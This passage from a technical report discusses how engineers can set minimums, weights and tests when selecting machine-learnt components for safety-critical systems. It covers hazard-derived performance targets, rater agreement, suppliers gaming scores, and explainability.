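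Engineers can avoid most of these problems by scoring measured quantities, such as missed people per 10,000. If a property can only be graded, they can set a minimum of "fair", because a minimum only requires the grades to be ranked. To turn a measured quantity into a score, the Government Analysis Function recommends asking people which level would be halfway in value between the worst and the best, and repeating this for each half. In its example of a crisis response service, an increase from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points, but an increase from 180 to 200 is worth only about 10. Engineers can compare differences between the resulting scores but not ratios, so a component that scores 0.8 is not twice as good as one that scores 0.4.

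### Deriving a performance minimum from a hazard target

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive a minimum performance requirement for a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs as they taxi. A network processes images from a forward-facing camera to detect the signs. The pilots remain the main protection, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to allocate 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so the limit becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

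The network processes 12 images while there is still time to stop, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability of missing it altogether is

Σ_{i=7}^{12} [12! / (i! (12 − i)!)] pⁱ (1 − p)^(12−i).

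This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the maximum p at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network has to find the sign in at least 90% of images that contain one. At 90%, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit.

A network that is wrong in one image out of ten can therefore meet a target of two failures in 10,000, but only if its misses are independent. Pai accepts that they aren't, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene, and argues that engineers may use the assumption to set the requirement but not to verify it. Suppose the network misses 1% of signs in every image of them, perhaps because they are faded, and misses the others independently in 9% of images. It still finds signs in about 90% of images, but it fails on at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the limit. The 90% minimum is useful for rejecting weak candidates early. A candidate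 that passes should also meet the original limit on whole encounters with signs. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 encounters without a failure.

Pai also uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many images engineers need to check the network's error rate. They need about 26,400 independent images to limit the chance that the measured rate is off by more than 0.012 (half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124) to 0.1%. Twelve frames of the same sign would not count as twelve independent images. Pai's requirements cover only scenes that contain a sign, so a network that reported a sign in every image would pass. Engineers would therefore need a separate limit on false alarms.

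The 90% figure is low partly because the failure is minor and partly because the system combines 12 images. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) instead takes its targets from a specification for safety sensors, which leads to a required performance of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at SIL 3. Few developers could test a network to that standard. Where no failure-rate target exists, the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) suggests basing acceptance criteria on the performance of an existing system, on current standards, or on the views of experts and users.

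A hazard target can also provide a minimum for predictability, if the system can enter a safe state whenever it expects the component to fail. If the component would fail dangerously in a fraction m of cases, and the system foresees a fraction c of those failures in time, the remaining failures are

m(1 − c).

If m is 1% and the limit is 0.1%, the system must predict at least 90% of the dangerous failures. If the component had half as many failures, the system would need to predict only 80% of them. The engineers therefore don't have to choose a weight for predictability, but they also have to count how often the system stops when the component would have succeeded.

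### How closely expert raters agree

Minimums that come from a hazard analysis are only as reliable as the analysis. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) asked 12 car safety practitioners to assess a slow driverless pod. The practitioners worked in three groups, and some switched groups between rounds. In the second round, two groups graded a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist as ASIL C, while the third decided that ordinary quality management, three levels lower, was enough. The practitioners then received written rules for judging severity and controllability. By the last round, all three groups agreed on the pod's other hazard, unintended braking, but they still differed by up to two levels on the collision. The spread of controllability grades increased after the rules were introduced,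 apparently because people interpreted the rules differently.

Raters agree more when they answer specific questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people assessed threats to a system for payments by AI agents. They judged 21 factors for each threat, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band. The result matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 cases. Agreement also depends on the type of evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded 30 cases from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade in 60% of cases and were within one grade in 96.7%, though random grades would be that close about 63% of the time. Most disagreements arose where a document described a safeguard but the assessors had nothing to inspect.

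More precise questions won't help if raters disagree about what is acceptable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers on mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes answers, partly because they held different views of what AI should do in that field. Explainability may cause similar disputes, since an investigator and a pilot can reasonably disagree about what makes a good explanation.

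Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, conclude that the average of several experts' estimates is a better choice than one expert picked at random, and that complicated ways of combining estimates have no proven advantage. Suppose a detector misses 3% of people and two experts estimate 1% and 7%. Their errors are 2 and 4 points, but their average of 4% is off by only 1. If they had estimated 5% and 7%, the average would be off by 3 points, the same as the expected error from picking one of them at random. PTCOG's warning about averages doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns grades, which aren't quantities as miss rates are.

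Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared hospital teams' scores for the use of two antibiotics with the hospital's incident reports and found no significant correlation, though incident reports are usually incomplete and so are an imperfect check on the scores. The teams had also left out missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often, and even a perfect scoring method can't account for a failure that nobody has listed.

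### When the score becomes a target

Once a contract or an approval depends on a score, people have a reason to improve the score without improving the component. Direct evidence of this for learned components is scarce. The nearest example comes from Khastgir and colleagues, who say that car makers are always drawn towards lower ASILs because higher ones make development more expensive. They say this bias may contribute to inconsistent grades, but they did not measure the effect.

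In the three-candidate example, every supplier could propose weights that make its own product win. The small network's supplier might suggest 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, which would give its network a score of 0.770, compared with 0.761 for the large network and 0.740 for the rules. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) examines the same issue in the OECD's Better Life Index, which ranks countries. The paper notes that most such indices have only a brief justification for their weights, and that readers rarely know how much different weights would change the ranking.

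Suppliers can also manipulate the measurements. If predictability is measured by the average error of the best forecast, a supplier can halve that error by adding enough obvious successes to double the test set. The component would be no more predictable in the difficult scenes. For explainability, a supplier could try a dozen explanation methods and submit the one with the most reassuring pictures.

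The buyer can prevent much of this by fixing the weights, minimums and measurements before any supplier submits a product, and by keeping the test cases secret. Swing weights depend on the worst and best levels, which can also be set in advance. The Government Analysis Function allows analysts to base these levels on the range that matters for the task, without knowing the options. Adding a very weak candidate then can't change the other candidates' scores by creating a new worst level.

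### Does explainability need its own score?

The argument against scoring explainability separately is that it is often a means to something the other scores already measure. If a heat map helps developers find and correct a fault, the component's performance improves. If an explanation shows that a detector struggles with reflections, engineers can predict its failures better. A separate score would count these benefits twice. The UK guides advise against such double counting. They recommend criteria that describe what people need, rather than ways to achieve it, and that do not directly influence each other. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* adds that correlation between criteria is a reason to drop one only if there is a clear causal link.

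Giving explainability its own score can decide which component ranks first. In the example, the rules came first only because of that score. If the engineers drop it and keep the other two weights in the same proportion, at 0.625 and 0.375, the rules fall to last place with 0.731 and the two networks tie at 0.781.

Some benefits of explainability do not appear in a component's scores for performance or predictability. After an accident, explainability can help investigators find out why the component failed and help courts decide who was responsible. What investigators learn can also improve the hazard analysis of later systems, though Khastgir and colleagues warn that investigations never reveal every possible cause. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) treats transparency as a separate dimension, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides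 reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with no separate place for explainability. That is reasonable for reliability, but a buyer may also care about accountability.

The best compromise is to score explainability separately only for investigation and accountability, and to credit explanations that help developers by counting the improvements they lead to. The separate score should directly measure how well each candidate serves those two purposes. For example, engineers could plant known faults in copies of each candidate, give investigators the recordings from a simulated accident, and count how many faults they identify within a week. If a law requires an explanation for operators, as the EU Machinery Regulation sometimes does, that should be a minimum requirement, because a high score elsewhere can't make up for breaking the law.

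Even then, a simple sum may be wrong, because it assumes that the value of explainability relative to performance does not depend on anything else. An engineer asked how much performance to give up for better explanations might well say that it depends on how predictable the component is. The Government Analysis Function treats such an answer as a warning that analysts should redefine the criteria.

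### A selection procedure

*The Trade Study Process* (2021), from MITRE, a US non-profit that advises the government, divides a comparison of options into nine steps, from planning to reporting. It places identifying the alternatives before setting the criteria, whereas NASA recommends defining the criteria first. NASA's order better protects against criteria that favour a particular product. For a learned component, the procedure could be as follows.

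1. Fix the function, its operating conditions and its integrity level. A second team should independently repeat the hazard grading that determines the level. Khastgir and colleagues consider this too costly for car makers as a general practice, but engineers could limit it to the few hazards that decide the result.
2. Set the minimums. Derive those for performance and, where possible, predictability from the hazard target, and take those for explainability from the law and from what investigators and operators need.
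3. Choose a measurement for each property, and collect evidence that assessors can inspect.
4. Test the candidates, record the uncertainty of each result, and reject any candidate that does not clearly meet every minimum.
5. Compare the survivors. If one is at least as good as the others on every criterion and better on some, choose it without using weights. Otherwise, use swing weights.
6. Change the weights, scores and minimums within reasonable limits, and report whether the winner changes.

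For the third step, *PredictaBoard* (2025) measures performance and predictability together. It pairs each language model with an assessor and plots the model's accuracy on the cases that remain when it refuses those with a low forecast. An engineer can read from this curve how many cases a component would have to refuse to reach the required performance. That number is easier to discuss with an operator than a predictability score of 0.75, because each refusal means a stopped machine or a handover to a person.

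In the fourth step, the number of tests can determine whether a candidate meets the minimum. Suppose the small network's performance score of 0.80 is the share of tests it passed. After 100 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88, so the network clears the minimum of 0.70. After 50 tests, the interval runs from 0.69 to 0.91, which extends below the minimum, so the engineers should test further before they accept the network. Real safety functions need far stricter minimums and far more tests.

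MITRE recommends the last step only "if needed", but it is always worth doing for a safety function. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives an example in which option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others by five points each, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. However, the guide lists C's score on the first criterion as 40 in one table and 80 in the next. With 40, A would win under both sets of weights. Engineers should therefore check the scores as carefully as the weights, starting with those that could change the winner.
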